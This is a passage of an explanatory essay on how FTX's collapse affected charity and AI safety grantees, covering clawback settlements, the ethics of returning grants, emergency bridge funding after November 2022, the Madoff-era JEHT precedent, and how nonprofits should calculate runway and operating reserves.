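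GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health and poverty, received $1.5 million of FTX money through another nonprofit, the New Venture Fund, and passed it on to its top charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024. In exchange, the top charities no longer had to worry about losing money they had presumably used long before.

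CarbonPlan, a small organization that studies climate solutions, received $200,000 from FTX's charitable arm in the summer of 2021 without asking for it or agreeing to accept it. After some agonizing, it kept the money and used much of it for research on carbon offsets and blockchains. At the end of December 2023, the FTX estate's lawyers emailed to ask for it back. Freeman (2024), in *We're returning our unsolicited donation from FTX*, wrote that the loss was painful but had little effect on CarbonPlan's plans. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups, returned all its FTX money after settlement talks.

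These cases suggest an organization that settled early and could pay usually had to return nearly all of the recent money. They provide little evidence about organizations that couldn't pay.

### Lightcone and the Center for AI Safety

Lightcone is the best-documented case of an AI safety grantee that ended up in court. It had already spent most of its FTX money when the exchange failed. Protos reported that the FTX estate sued Lightcone in 2024 for about $5 million, which the estate said had helped buy a former hotel in Berkeley.

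Habryka gave a different account. Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants, mostly for its offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research. The other $1 million was a deposit FTX had put up while Lightcone was buying the hotel. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and the deposit was due back to FTX. By then nobody at FTX was answering, so the deposit stayed with the company handling the sale. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned the deposit and had tried to help the estate collect it.

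Before the lawsuit, Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, or about 17.5% of the grants. The estate refused without making a counteroffer. One commenter pointed out that Lightcone's ability to pay might not matter much if a settlement also released CFAR, its legal parent. The estate's lawyers did not distinguish between the two. Habryka had set up a separate corporation for Lightcone in October 2022, but its only activity had been receiving a $50 deposit.

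The estate also complained that its letters had gone unanswered. Habryka admitted that some had. He had spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and as far as he could remember, every one told him to wait before replying. He later thought this advice was a mistake.

The case ended in a settlement in 2024. According to Lightcone's fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone returned about half of the FTX money and spent another 15% on legal fees. On grants of $4 million, that would be about $2 million returned and $600,000 in fees. The case also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year. Lightcone could pay only because its backers advanced $1.7 million, some of it in place of later donations.

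Lightcone therefore kept about a third of the value of its grants, while Effective Ventures kept none of its 2022 money. This is weak evidence that fighting a clawback saves money, because Lightcone had little left for the estate to take and still settled for more than twice what it first offered.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on AI risk, received $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that in the fall of 2023 the estate was investigating whether it could recover the money. There seems to be no public record of the outcome. The Center may have settled privately, as many nonprofits did, or the estate may have dropped the matter.

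The estate gave up some large claims after suing. In July 2025, it agreed to dismiss six lawsuits over about $28.75 million in political donations (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*).

### The November 2024 deadline

An estate normally has two years from the start of a bankruptcy to file these lawsuits, so the FTX estate had until November 2024. It sued Goodly on 8 November, days before the deadline, and apparently did not ask the court for more time.

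For most grantees this was the end of the matter, even if they had received a demand letter, because neither letters nor negotiations stop the clock. There were exceptions:

- The estate could continue any suit it had already filed, like the one against Goodly.
- Some recipients may have signed a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline while the two sides talk.
- Grantees abroad could face claims under their own country's law. One recipient in New Zealand was waiting out a six-year limit there, though without much worry about a small grant.
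- If the trust wins a case against a first recipient, it gets up to another year to pursue whoever that recipient passed the money to.

The deadline helped people with small grants most. A commenter on the Effective Ventures settlement said the estate's senior lawyers charged about $2,000 an hour. At that rate, ten hours of their time would use up a $20,000 grant. Some people with grants under $50,000 did get letters, and those who settled quickly may have returned money that the estate would never have sued for. Elizabeth got one email that looked like a scam, ignored it, and never heard from the estate again.

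### Whether to return the money anyway

Even after the legal risk had passed, grantees had to decide whether it was right to keep the money. Bankruptcy law doesn't settle this, since it can require innocent people to return money and let others keep stolen money because suing them would cost too much. In the Goodly case, Owens let the fraudulent transfer claims continue but dismissed a claim for unjust enrichment, which under Delaware law usually requires some wrongdoing or mistake. The trust had alleged nothing to suggest that Goodly wasn't an innocent recipient.

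In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, Elizabeth makes the most developed case for giving the money up. She had received $33,000 in two grants and had about 20% left. Her argument is mainly about incentives. Prosperity depends on people being able to trust strangers with their money, and every theft damages that trust. The usual way to discourage theft is to take the money from the thief. But if someone steals partly to fund AI safety research, and the research goes ahead, the thief still gets some of what they wanted. She concludes that grantees should avoid spending what is left on the thief's favorite causes, even if the thief goes to prison.

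She doesn't think people should return what they have already earned or spent. She includes in this the taxes owed on a grant, and the cost of moving home for an acquaintance who had quit a job and changed countries because of FTX money. She also thinks nobody should ruin their life to return unspent grant money.

One commenter agreed about individuals, who give up the chance to earn money elsewhere while they work on a grant, but wanted a stricter rule for charities. A cancer charity that spends $500,000 on cancer research has done what it exists to do, so repaying the money later leaves it roughly where it would have been without the fraud. This distinction is useful, but it overlooks the charity's staff. If the charity hired five people because of the grant and has to lay them off to repay it, those people bear much of the loss.

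One reason to hold the money is that a grantee can return it later but can't easily recover it after sending it to the wrong place. In November 2022 nobody knew who the victims were, how much they would recover, or whether money returned to the foundation would ever reach them. ARC thought its grant "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, but it waited for a responsible way to return it. It also said it might change its mind if customers were made whole. This was sensible for ARC, which had other funders, but a group with no other income would have had to close if it held the money for two years without spending it.

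The best case for spending the money starts with the promises grantees had made to other people. They had accepted the money in good faith and used it to hire staff and sign leases, and the people relying on those commitments were innocent too. Returning the money also helped victims less than it seemed to, because lawyers took part of it. And if the work was as important as the grantees believed, stopping it would harm people who had nothing to do with FTX. A grantee who thinks AI could kill everyone will find this last argument hard to dismiss. But it is close to the reasoning that may have led Bankman-Fried to take the money, and it would justify keeping almost any stolen money that went to a good enough cause. The argument about existing promises is stronger because it covers only commitments made before the fraud came out.

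### What the repayment of customers changed

In May 2024 FTX announced that it had enough to pay 98% of its creditors 118% of what they were owed, and the rest 100%, according to BTW Media's *Bankrupt exchange FTX moves to end litigation*. Fortune (2025) also reports that nearly all customers were to be repaid in full. Some of this money came from the AI boom. The estate sold about two thirds of FTX's stake in Anthropic for $884 million, according to *The New York Times*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). That sale raised more than twelve times what the estate had collected from nonprofits by May 2024.

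These percentages use cryptocurrency prices from November 2022, when the market was very low. Elizabeth, writing after the 2024 deadline, put bitcoin at about six times its price at the bankruptcy. A customer who had $10,000 of bitcoin on FTX would get about $11,800 under the plan, but the same bitcoin would have been worth about $60,000. So customers lost a great deal, even though they legally count as repaid.

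The repayment weakens the argument that grants should be returned because customers needed the money. By 2024 the charities' share was tiny compared with what the estate had, and the anonymous nonprofit representative believed that under the plan any extra money would go to government fines. If so, a grantee who returned $6,000 to help a customer who had lost bitcoin would not have helped that customer. Effective Ventures had settled before the May announcement, when the customers' prospects looked worse. ARC returned its grant in 2024, although it had left itself the option not to.

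Elizabeth's argument about incentives still holds even though customers were repaid, because they never agreed to risk their money on FTX's investments, which did well partly by luck. When she tried to act on her argument, she emailed the estate for months at the address it had set up for voluntary returns and got no reply. She decided that if this continued she would give the money to Feeding America, a network of food banks, because she knew nobody who worked there and FTX had shown no interest in American poverty. Another grantee waited for the deadline to pass and then donated an entire small grant to global poverty charities.

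Giving up unspent money seems right when the recipient can do so without real hardship. Money spent before the collapse is a harder case, because a charity can only repay it with other people's donations. In 2023, Habryka asked Lightcone's two biggest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing bills.

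## Emergency bridge funding after November 2022

Lightcone wanted money to repay FTX's creditors, but in November 2022 many other grantees had a more urgent need to pay the next month's rent and salaries. Bridge funding is short-term money that keeps a project running until it finds lasting support or closes.

Suppose a group loses a $300,000 grant that was meant to last a year. Another donor could make a replacement grant for the full amount, or give $75,000 as a bridge to cover three months of work while the group applies elsewhere. It could also lend the $75,000, but a group with no income has no obvious way to repay a loan. A fourth option is a closing grant, which pays for notice periods and finishing up. Funders sometimes call this a tie-off grant. The Ford Foundation's grant record *Tides Center* lists one of $100,000 for a journalism training project that ran from January 2009 to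 April 2010.

A bridge grant and a closing grant can be the same size and cover the same three months. The difference is whether the funder and grantee expect the work to continue or wind down afterward, and in November 2022 often neither knew which would happen.

### The emergency schemes

Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organization, opened an emergency fund on 13 November, two days after the bankruptcy. Future Fund grantees could request up to $10,000 if it would help them substantially, and the form took less than ten minutes. Nonlinear modeled the fund on Covid Fast Grants, which had funded pandemic research quickly. The money came from Nonlinear's staff and from donors who were earning to give. The budget was small, and Nonlinear later closed the fund and referred applicants to larger funders. It doesn't seem to have published how many people it paid. The Future Fund's grants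 under $50,000 had averaged $17,000, so a payment near the limit would have replaced more than half of an average grant in that range.

Open Philanthropy could pay far more but was more selective. It invited applications from affected grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community (people who try to improve the very long-term future). Grantees could apply if the Future Fund had never paid them, or if it had but they wanted to set the money aside. Anyone who had expected money from an intermediary that was waiting for FTX could also apply, as could groups with plenty of runway. One applicant reported that the form's instructions were to attach what people had sent to the Future Fund and not to write anything new.

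Applicants still had to meet the standard for Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants, although its staff would give some weight to stability after the sudden shock. The staff warned that they might turn down a sizeable fraction of applicants. They aimed to answer urgent requests by the applicant's deadline and the rest within six weeks.

One commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee grantees against clawbacks, so that they could keep spending the money they had. A staff member said Open Philanthropy didn't expect to. Another commenter explained that a guarantee could encourage lawsuits, because an estate has little reason to sue a penniless student unless a billionaire's foundation has agreed to cover the student's losses. The estate never sued most small grantees, but that doesn't show a guarantee would have been cheap, since the estate might have sued more of them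 if they had been covered.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, already had a way to make grants quickly. Earlier in 2022, it had given about 20 volunteers their own grant budgets, totaling roughly $4 million (*Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*). Each volunteer's budget grows or shrinks depending on how SFF's regular process later rates their grants. Tallinn doubled these budgets after FTX failed (*SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*), and SFF put the total at about $10 million (*SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*).

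Only charities and projects hosted by charities could apply, which ruled out most individuals. One commenter understood that SFF had not enlarged its main budget, so the extra money was probably an advance on the next round. An advance helps a group that would otherwise close in January, but it leaves less for later applicants.

In *Open Thread 250* (2022), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked potential new funders to email him, but warned charities that he did not expect to fill "more than a few percent of the hole". He told donors with more than $250,000 to contact Open Philanthropy and sent everyone else to Nonlinear, according to an email that JanB posted with Alexander's permission. Open Philanthropy had set that threshold for what it called logistical reasons. Someone with $50,000 to give therefore had to trust Nonlinear, which Alexander said he didn't know well,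 or find grantees without help.

| Scheme | Who could apply | Size | Speed | Standard | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Future Fund grantees | Under $10,000 | As soon as possible | Substantial help to the grantee | None found |
| Open Philanthropy | Affected grantees in its longtermist fields | No stated limit | Six weeks, or sooner if urgent | Its usual one, with some weight on continuity | A total for individuals only |
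| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Charities and projects they host | About $10 million in all | Ahead of the next regular round | Each volunteer's judgment, rated later | No separate figure for FTX grantees found |

Grantees could also get help finding work. On 21 November High Impact Professionals, a group that helps people find jobs they think will do good, announced *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees*. The service collected people's details, shared them with organizations that were hiring, and listed candidates in a public directory if they agreed. Rational Animations, a video producer, replied to the announcement that it might hire some grantees as contractors. Five months later High Impact Professionals did not know how many people had found jobs, because it had not yet surveyed them or the employers.

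### The rescuer's own pause

As FTX was failing, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced that it would pause most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and longtermist community building, the same three fields its emergency call covered. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it expected many more applicants now that the other large funder was gone. It also had less to give, partly because Meta stock had fallen. It would have to be more selective but did not yet know how much more.

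During the pause, Open Philanthropy would still honor its existing commitments and pay to avoid serious disruption at its core grantees. It would also make some urgent grants, especially small ones, if they seemed very likely to meet whatever standard it settled on. These exceptions protected groups that it already supported. A new group with a large budget and no history with Open Philanthropy was probably in the worst position.

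Open Philanthropy ended the pause around the end of December, and Karnofsky announced this on 30 January 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. To set a new funding standard, the staff had ranked nearly all of their longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. They divided the list into tiers and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. They decided to fund grants at least as good as those in the fourth tier, and to fund the fifth tier under some conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

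About 40% of the dollars in Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist grantmaking had gone to grants in the fourth tier or better, and about 70% to grants in the fifth or better. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would qualify under the new bar. He expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. But he expected to end support for more grantees than usual, while giving them time to plan.

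Karnofsky gave little public detail about the funding bar because the staff defined it by comparison with particular past grants. A project with bridge funding could not easily tell whether a longer grant was likely. One commenter involved with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, said this kind of uncertainty put off potential founders.

Open Philanthropy was also short of staff time. Ajeya Cotra had only started making grants there that fall. In *New roles on my team* (2023), she recalled that she was soon working full time on "FTXFF bailout grants" until about late January. She was then the only person there who focused mainly on technical AI safety until October 2023, and had no time to open an application form. The bailout work probably delayed some ordinary grants to groups that had never dealt with FTX.

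Other funders slowed down as well. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports community-building projects, was part of Effective Ventures, which was worried about money it had itself received from FTX. In December people shared their experiences in a forum thread, *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking*. One participant was from High Impact Engineers, whose grant the fund had approved in September. Effective Ventures had first told the group that payments were on hold, then that its grant would go ahead. The group signed an agreement, but a week later the money was still delayed.

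The head of EA Funds, which ran the Infrastructure Fund, replied that it was still paying grants and judging applications, but more slowly, especially for large grants. Urgent cases could get faster treatment, and people affected by FTX could also try Open Philanthropy. But High Impact Engineers had been waiting since September for a committed grant from a funder that was still operating. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *June 2023* (2023) report lists 264 grants recommended in 2022, worth $11.3 million, so a general slowdown could have delayed many small projects. The legal uncertainty may also have reduced donations. One commenter feared that Effective Ventures' creditors could reach money given to EA Funds, and decided not to donate through the charities that year.

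### What grantees received

The only exact total for any of these schemes seems to be the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy recommended for individual grantees' career transitions, a figure it last updated in March 2024. That would cover about 44 people at $17,000 each, but the actual number of recipients is unknown. The money was for people who had to change plans, so much of it was probably closer to closing grants than to bridge funding.

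Open Philanthropy listed its grants to organizations separately and gave no combined figure. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, mentioned the program for FTX grantees in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, but did not say how much it had paid or how many recipients it had. Organizations were probably owed most of the roughly $90 million that the Future Fund reportedly left unpaid, so comparing the career-transition total with that sum, of which it is less than 1%, understates the size of the rescue.

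Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have said how many people applied or how many it rejected. Five months after the call for applications, a forum user asked how many grants it had led to and got no answer. In April 2023, Howcroft was still reporting on researchers who had lost promised money and others who were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to.

Some grantees did not fit the largest scheme. The Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, which supports online education for gifted children in India, had expected several years of Future Fund money and was looking for other donors, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*. Open Philanthropy thought only a small proportion of the Fund's grantees worked on global health or animal welfare, and had contacted those that it knew of and that might suit its other programs.

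### The JEHT Foundation in 2008

The JEHT Foundation, which supported criminal justice reform and human rights, closed after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud came to light in December 2008. It made $26.4 million in grants in 2006, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Three Foundations Close After Losing Money in Alleged Ponzi Scheme* (2008). Like the Future Fund, it had no endowment. Its founders, whose fortune Madoff managed, gave it money each year. Youth Today (2008) reported that JEHT's president told grantees it could not pay outstanding grants or the remaining instalments of multi-year ones. The Picower Foundation, which supported some of the same groups, collapsed because of the same fraud.

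The first rescue after the Madoff fraud was a public appeal by the activist group MoveOn, which raised more than $635,000 in three days from donations averaging less than $60, according to Beck's *Foundations help nonprofits hurt in Madoff affair*. Two large foundations, Atlantic Philanthropies and George Soros's Open Society Institute, each matched up to $300,000. The resulting $1.2 million went to four organizations that had worked with MoveOn, which said it had not chosen them by need.

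Three larger foundations, Atlantic, Open Society and Ford, then jointly hired a consultant to find out what JEHT's grantees needed, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Feeling the Loss* (2009). Atlantic also put $2.46 million into *The JEHT Fund*, which gave a year of emergency and transition support to groups that both Atlantic and JEHT had funded. Nobody seems to have done a similar joint survey of grantees in 2022, although Alexander wrote that Open Philanthropy was getting advice from the Future Fund's former staff.

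Open Society Institute's *Open Society Stories 2009* (2010) reports that the institute raised its spending by $95 million in 2009, to about $636 million, partly to cover shortfalls at important partners. It was responding to the whole recession, not only to Madoff. The institute spent more in the crisis, while Open Philanthropy paused, and the difference was partly due to luck with investments. Soros had made $1.1 billion in 2008 and Atlantic's endowment had fallen by only about 15%, whereas Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value in 2022.

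The help covered only part of the loss. The Vera Institute of Justice had expected nearly $2 million from JEHT in 2009 and got $200,000 from another foundation. Human Rights First lost more than $1 million a year from JEHT and Picower together, on top of its losses from the recession, and laid off 11 of its 68 staff. Human Rights Watch, one of the four groups in the MoveOn appeal, still laid off 12 of its 270 staff. Atlantic and Open Society promised to help many grantees in 2009 but did not commit to replacing JEHT's money after that.

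The Equal Justice Initiative, which represents prisoners in Alabama, was more exposed. JEHT provided nearly a quarter of its annual budget, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *EJI Loses Biggest Funder Due to Madoff Scheme* (2009). The first payment of a new three-year, $1.5 million grant had been due that December. The grant would have covered 85% of a program challenging life sentences for people sentenced at 13 or 14. The group had 20 of these cases under way and could not afford to take on another 53 it had found. Its founder, Bryan Stevenson, told the Chronicle in April 2009 that he had spoken to other foundations but had not yet received support. Ford approved $525,000 over two years that month, according to the Ford Foundation's *Equal Justice Initiative* grant record. This was about half of what JEHT had promised per year, though Ford did not describe it as a replacement.

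Most of these groups had other donors, so they could lay off some staff and carry on. An AI safety group with two employees and one funder could not cut its staff by a tenth. It had to replace most of its budget, and if one emergency funder provided the money, the group depended on a single funder again.

### Projects the rescuer would not normally fund

Suppose a team that lost its Future Fund grant spends $30,000 a month, and an emergency funder thinks a dollar given to the team does 60% as much good as a dollar in the weakest grant the funder would normally make. Supporting the team for a year costs $360,000, and the funder gives up the good that $144,000 would have done in that weakest grant. Three months of support costs $90,000 and reduces that loss to $36,000. It also gives another donor time to consider the team, and lets the team close in good order if no one else funds it.

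A commenter on Karnofsky's November announcement recommended something like three-month exit grants, to give people time to move to something else. The commenter argued that FTX's support did not prove a project was good, and that weak projects might spend years waiting for a funder who never came.

Others wanted Open Philanthropy to be more generous. One commenter pointed out that these projects had the same people and ideas as before, had already been vetted, and lacked only money, so each extra dollar should do an unusual amount of good. The commenter suggested asking the Future Fund's old team which grants they were most enthusiastic about and starting with those. This was a sensible way to save time, but the Fund's vetting had sometimes been light, especially for regrants.

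The same commenter pointed out that a funder that expects to lower its bar later should do so now, because otherwise it will lose projects it would soon be glad to support. If the shortage is going to last, bridging a project in the hope that the same funder will later support it mostly delays the project's closure. By January 2023, Karnofsky was planning on the assumption that, for several years, good projects would grow faster than the available money. On that assumption, a project below Open Philanthropy's bar had little reason to expect Open Philanthropy to fund it later, so bridging it made sense mainly if another donor might take over.

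But many Future Fund projects were not known to be below the bar. Many came from regrantors looking for newcomers, and Open Philanthropy had probably never assessed them. Bridge funding gave it time to do so while it was short of staff and still deciding on its own standard. The case for a bridge is therefore much stronger for these projects than for ones Open Philanthropy had already rejected.

Alexander expected the rescuers to help even charities that were "marginal by their usual quality standards". He thought they wanted to show that people could do charity work in the effective altruism movement without suddenly losing their funding. He called this honorable, but advised donors who didn't care about the movement's reputation to choose charities for themselves. The argument is a good reason to help someone who quit a job because of a promised grant, but a less convincing reason to keep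 a weak organization open, since a funder can treat the staff decently by paying for their notice period and job search.

None of the funders seems to have published how many bridged projects later found lasting support, so we can't tell from the 2022 schemes whether bridging weak projects works. For a project that the bridge funder has assessed and would not normally support, about three months of funding with a firm end date seems best. If the end date is vague, staff may turn down other jobs while they wait for a renewal, and could end up worse off than if the funder had refused at once.

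## Runway and reserves: counting the months an organization can last

A team with three months of bridge funding and a firm end date knows when its money will run out. In November 2022 most other grantees had to work out that date for themselves, and two people looking at the same bank balance could get very different answers. The formula is simple:

runway in months = usable money ÷ monthly net spending

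Net spending is what an organization pays out each month, minus income it can rely on, such as fees from customers. Usable money is money the organization has, or is sure to receive in time, and can spend on the work it wants to keep going.

### One bank balance, four answers

Suppose that in mid-November 2022 an organization spends $100,000 a month and earns nothing. It holds $600,000, of which $300,000 came from FTX in September. FTX has promised it another $900,000, and a different funder owes it $200,000 under a signed agreement.

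| What the organization counts | Usable money | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it holds or expects | $1,700,000 | 17 months |
| The same, without FTX's promise | $800,000 | 8 months |
| The same, without the cash from FTX | $500,000 | 5 months |
| The same, after keeping $150,000 for wind-down costs | $350,000 | 3.5 months |

A month earlier, the organization would probably have told its staff that it had money for a year and a half. Its accounts could have supported this, because an unconditional promise counts as income as soon as the donor makes it.

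Once FTX is bankrupt, the organization clearly can't count on the money FTX promised. Whether to set aside the September payment is more of a judgment call, because the bankruptcy estate might or might not claw it back. After reserving money for wind-down costs, the organization has 3.5 months of runway if it loses the payment and 6.5 if it keeps it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is five months, but an organization that planned on five could run out six weeks early. It should plan on 3.5 and treat the other three as a possible extension.

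Wind-down costs are the costs of closing in good order: notice pay, leases, taxes, legal fees and promises to others. Founders can easily leave them out because people dislike budgeting for closure, but an organization that operates until its account is empty can't pay its staff's last salaries.

Even the 3.5 months depend on when the other funder pays. Only $300,000 of the cash in the account came from sources other than FTX. If the organization keeps $150,000 of that for closing, it can operate for six weeks before it needs the $200,000 to arrive. Any runway that includes committed grants depends on payment dates in this way. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by an AI safety research group, reports more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025. Converting that strong position into months of runway would require knowing when each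 funder will pay and on what conditions.

Restricted cash, which a donor gave for a particular purpose, may not be available for an organization's general costs. Suppose $100,000 of the cash in the example was for a summer fellowship that hasn't started. The existing staff would then have 2.5 months of runway instead of 3.5. If the $100,000 was instead for a project whose salaries are already in the monthly budget, it would still count, but only toward that project's share of the costs.

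In 2025, Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and helps people become researchers, could get enough restricted money for particular research projects but ran short of money for the organization as a whole. That money came mostly from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller AI safety grantmaker.

Property is even harder to spend. The Wallace Foundation's *Managing nonprofit finances during coronavirus crisis* advises nonprofits to look at how quickly they can turn what they own into cash, and how freely they can use it. In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and owned outright a building worth about $1 million, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. On paper the building would have added four months to its runway, but Lightcone was having trouble borrowing against it because banks found the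 organization an unusual customer.

A runway is most useful when an organization compares it with the time it needs to find new money. When Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants after FTX failed, it expected to ask many applicants to wait a month or so, and thought it would probably fund them within three months. A cautious organization might have allowed four months for the application, the decision and the payment. In the example, four months of work plus wind-down costs comes to $550,000, and the organization has $500,000, so it is already two weeks late in applying. If it immediately cut spending to $80,000 a month, the $350,000 left after setting aside wind-down costs would last a little over four months.

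### How spending plans change the answer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now mainly campaigns to halt the race to build superintelligent AI, expected to end 2025 with $10 million. It had spent about $7.1 million that year (MIRI, 2025), and at that rate the money would last 17 months. Its middle estimate for 2026 spending was $8 million, which would make the money last 15 months. At the upper end of its projections, $10 million or more, the money would last 12 months at most, so growth could shorten its runway by five months.

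Subtracting earned income from spending can also make a runway look longer than it is. Lightcone Infrastructure runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. According to Lightcone's December 2025 appeal, the venue cost about $3.6 million in 2025 and earned about $3.2 million, while Lightcone's other projects used about $1.7 million of donations. Lightcone's net spending was $2.1 million a year, excluding a late mortgage payment, so $1 million would last almost six months. If bookings stopped and costs didn't fall, $1 million would last just over two months. Many of Lighthaven's customers run programs on AI safety and related subjects, so a shock to AI safety funding could reduce both bookings and donations.

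Large occasional bills cause a different error. Lightcone owes about $1 million in mortgage interest each year, and in 2024 it postponed a payment from November to the following March. It therefore faced two payments within 12 months and needed about $3 million. Lightcone estimated that the first million would last until May, the second until November, and the third only until the end of December, because the second interest payment would use most of it. Dividing evenly would have given four months for each million. An organization with bills like this needs a month-by-month forecast of its bank balance.

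Organizations can also lengthen their runway by cutting costs. Lightcone cut its annual spending from about $8 million to about $3 million after 2022. One reader asked whether it could also halve its salaries, which by the reader's count averaged about $230,000 for six people. Halving them would have saved about $700,000 a year, assuming everyone stayed.

### What an operating reserve is

An operating reserve is unrestricted money set aside to cover costs when expected income falls short. The *Operating Reserves Policy Toolkit* (2010) describes it as the part of unrestricted net assets that a nonprofit's board keeps or formally designates for emergencies. Net assets are what an organization owns minus what it owes.

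A reserve is an amount of money, while runway is a length of time. They often go together but don't have to. A group that receives three years of funding in advance has a long runway, but if it has budgeted every dollar for salaries and rent, it has no reserve to cover an unexpected legal bill.

A board can repurpose a reserve it has set aside for emergencies, but not a restricted fund, because the donor decided what that money is for. Nonprofit Accounting Basics recommends a written policy that requires managers to get the board's approval before spending the reserve.

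An endowment is much less useful than a reserve of the same size to an organization that has just lost all its other income. Endowments are meant to be permanent, and American states often limit how much a charity can withdraw from one each year. If the example organization could draw 5% a year from a $5 million endowment, it would get $250,000, enough for two and a half months of work each year. As a reserve, the same $5 million would last 50 months.

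People don't use "runway" and "reserves" consistently. *Nonprofit Leader Perceptions of Operating Reserves and Their Substitutes* finds that academics, consultants and nonprofit leaders can measure reserves in very different ways. When MIRI wrote that it wanted two years of reserves, it counted all the money it expected to have at the end of the year, not a separate emergency fund, so its target was closer to a runway target.

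### How many months are enough

The usual advice to nonprofits is to hold three to six months of expenses. The Kendeda Fund's *Operating reserves for organizational resilience* cites a recommended minimum of a quarter of the annual budget, even at the lowest point of the year. Many nonprofits have less. Georgetown University's *Using Operating Reserves During a Crisis*, from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, describes general agreement that reserves under three months signal financial weakness.

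Sources agree less on the maximum. Candid's *How much should my nonprofit have in its operating reserve?*, citing the consultancy Propel Nonprofits, puts it at two years' budget. *The operating reserve is your non-profit's financial safety net*, from the accounting firm KPM, says it may be a mistake to save more than a year's expenses without a particular purpose. It adds that groups with varied funding need smaller reserves, and that three to six months' reserves could pay for an orderly closing in the worst case.

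Propel adds that reserves are for "timing problems, not deficit problems". A nonprofit shouldn't use them to replace lost income unless it has a plan to find new income or cut costs soon. A grantee whose funder pays two months late has a timing problem. Most Future Fund grantees had a deficit because the money was never coming, so a reserve could only give them time to carry out such a plan.

These rules of thumb suit an organization that loses a small part of its income. They are generous for a charity with hundreds of donors but may be barely adequate for a group with one. For example, a group that spends $1.2 million a year and has a six-month reserve of $600,000 could cover a 10% loss of income for five years, but a 90% loss for less than seven months.

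Research on nonprofits supports holding larger reserves when revenue is less predictable. Irvin and Furneaux (2021), in *Surviving the Black Swan Event*, measured how much revenue varies in 25 types of nonprofit and calculated a reserve target for each. They warn that three months of reserves may be far too little for some. AI safety income seems fairly volatile. MIRI, for example, has received a lot from cryptocurrency holders in boom years, and thought that falling prices in late 2025 might have reduced its donations.

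Reserves seem to help, though perhaps not by much. Calabrese (2018), in *Do Operating Reserves Stabilize Spending by Nonprofit Organizations?*, followed American nonprofits from 1995 to 2011. Those with reserves cut spending less in downturns, but the effect was small. He concluded that six months of reserves is too little to fully maintain normal spending through a bad period, but may be enough to reduce the cuts while managers look for another solution.

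In a survey that Mason and Kim ran early in 2020, nonprofits with larger emergency savings were less likely to lay off staff or cut programs. This doesn't prove that the savings were the reason, since well-run organizations may be better both at saving and at getting through a crisis. Still, the savings probably helped at least a little.

Many nonprofits hold no operating reserve. Calabrese's *Running on Empty* found this problem in large organizations as well as small ones. It also found that nonprofits with concentrated public funding tended to have smaller reserves, even though a group with few funders has more to lose when one leaves. Calabrese suggests that nonprofits undervalue reserves because they are judged on how much they spend.

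### The case against large reserves

For AI safety groups, the most important objection to holding reserves is that money may soon do much less good than it would now. If the next few years decide how advanced AI turns out, a researcher hired in 2026 could matter much more than one hired in 2029. MIRI asked donors to help it save two years of expenses, and in the same appeal it told them that the next few years might be an especially important window.

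The charity evaluator SoGive had a similar argument with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological risks. According to Joshi in *SoGive rates Open Phil funded charity NTI "too rich"*, NTI held about $85 million and spent about $20 million a year. SoGive usually calls a charity "too rich" if it has unrestricted money it has no plan for, and that money would cover more than 18 months of spending without any new income. Joshi thought donors should give elsewhere and tell NTI why, so that it would start using its savings.

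One commenter wrote that a charity with three to five years of reserves holds three to five dollars in the bank for every dollar it spends in a year. Another replied that the money still gets spent eventually. If the charity spends a quarter of its reserves each year and earns 5% on the rest, a $1 donation pays for 25 cents of work in the first year, about 20 cents in the second and 16 cents in the third. The delay matters only if work done now is much more valuable than work done later.

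Many people in AI safety believe this. If each year of delay makes a dollar 30% less useful, the donation does about 56% as much good as it would if the charity spent it immediately (0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.75 × 1.05 × 0.7)).

That calculation makes an ordinary reserve look worse than it is, though, because an organization only has to fill it once and can then spend every new donation. For the organization that spends $100,000 a month, a six-month reserve is $600,000. On the same assumptions, holding it for a year forgoes about $160,000 worth of good. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the main funder disappears, that the reserve would save the organization half the time, and that closing would destroy $3 million worth of good. The reserve is then worth about $150,000 a year, so it roughly breaks even. A smaller reserve makes sense if the team seems easy to replace, and a larger one if the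 funder seems more likely to disappear.

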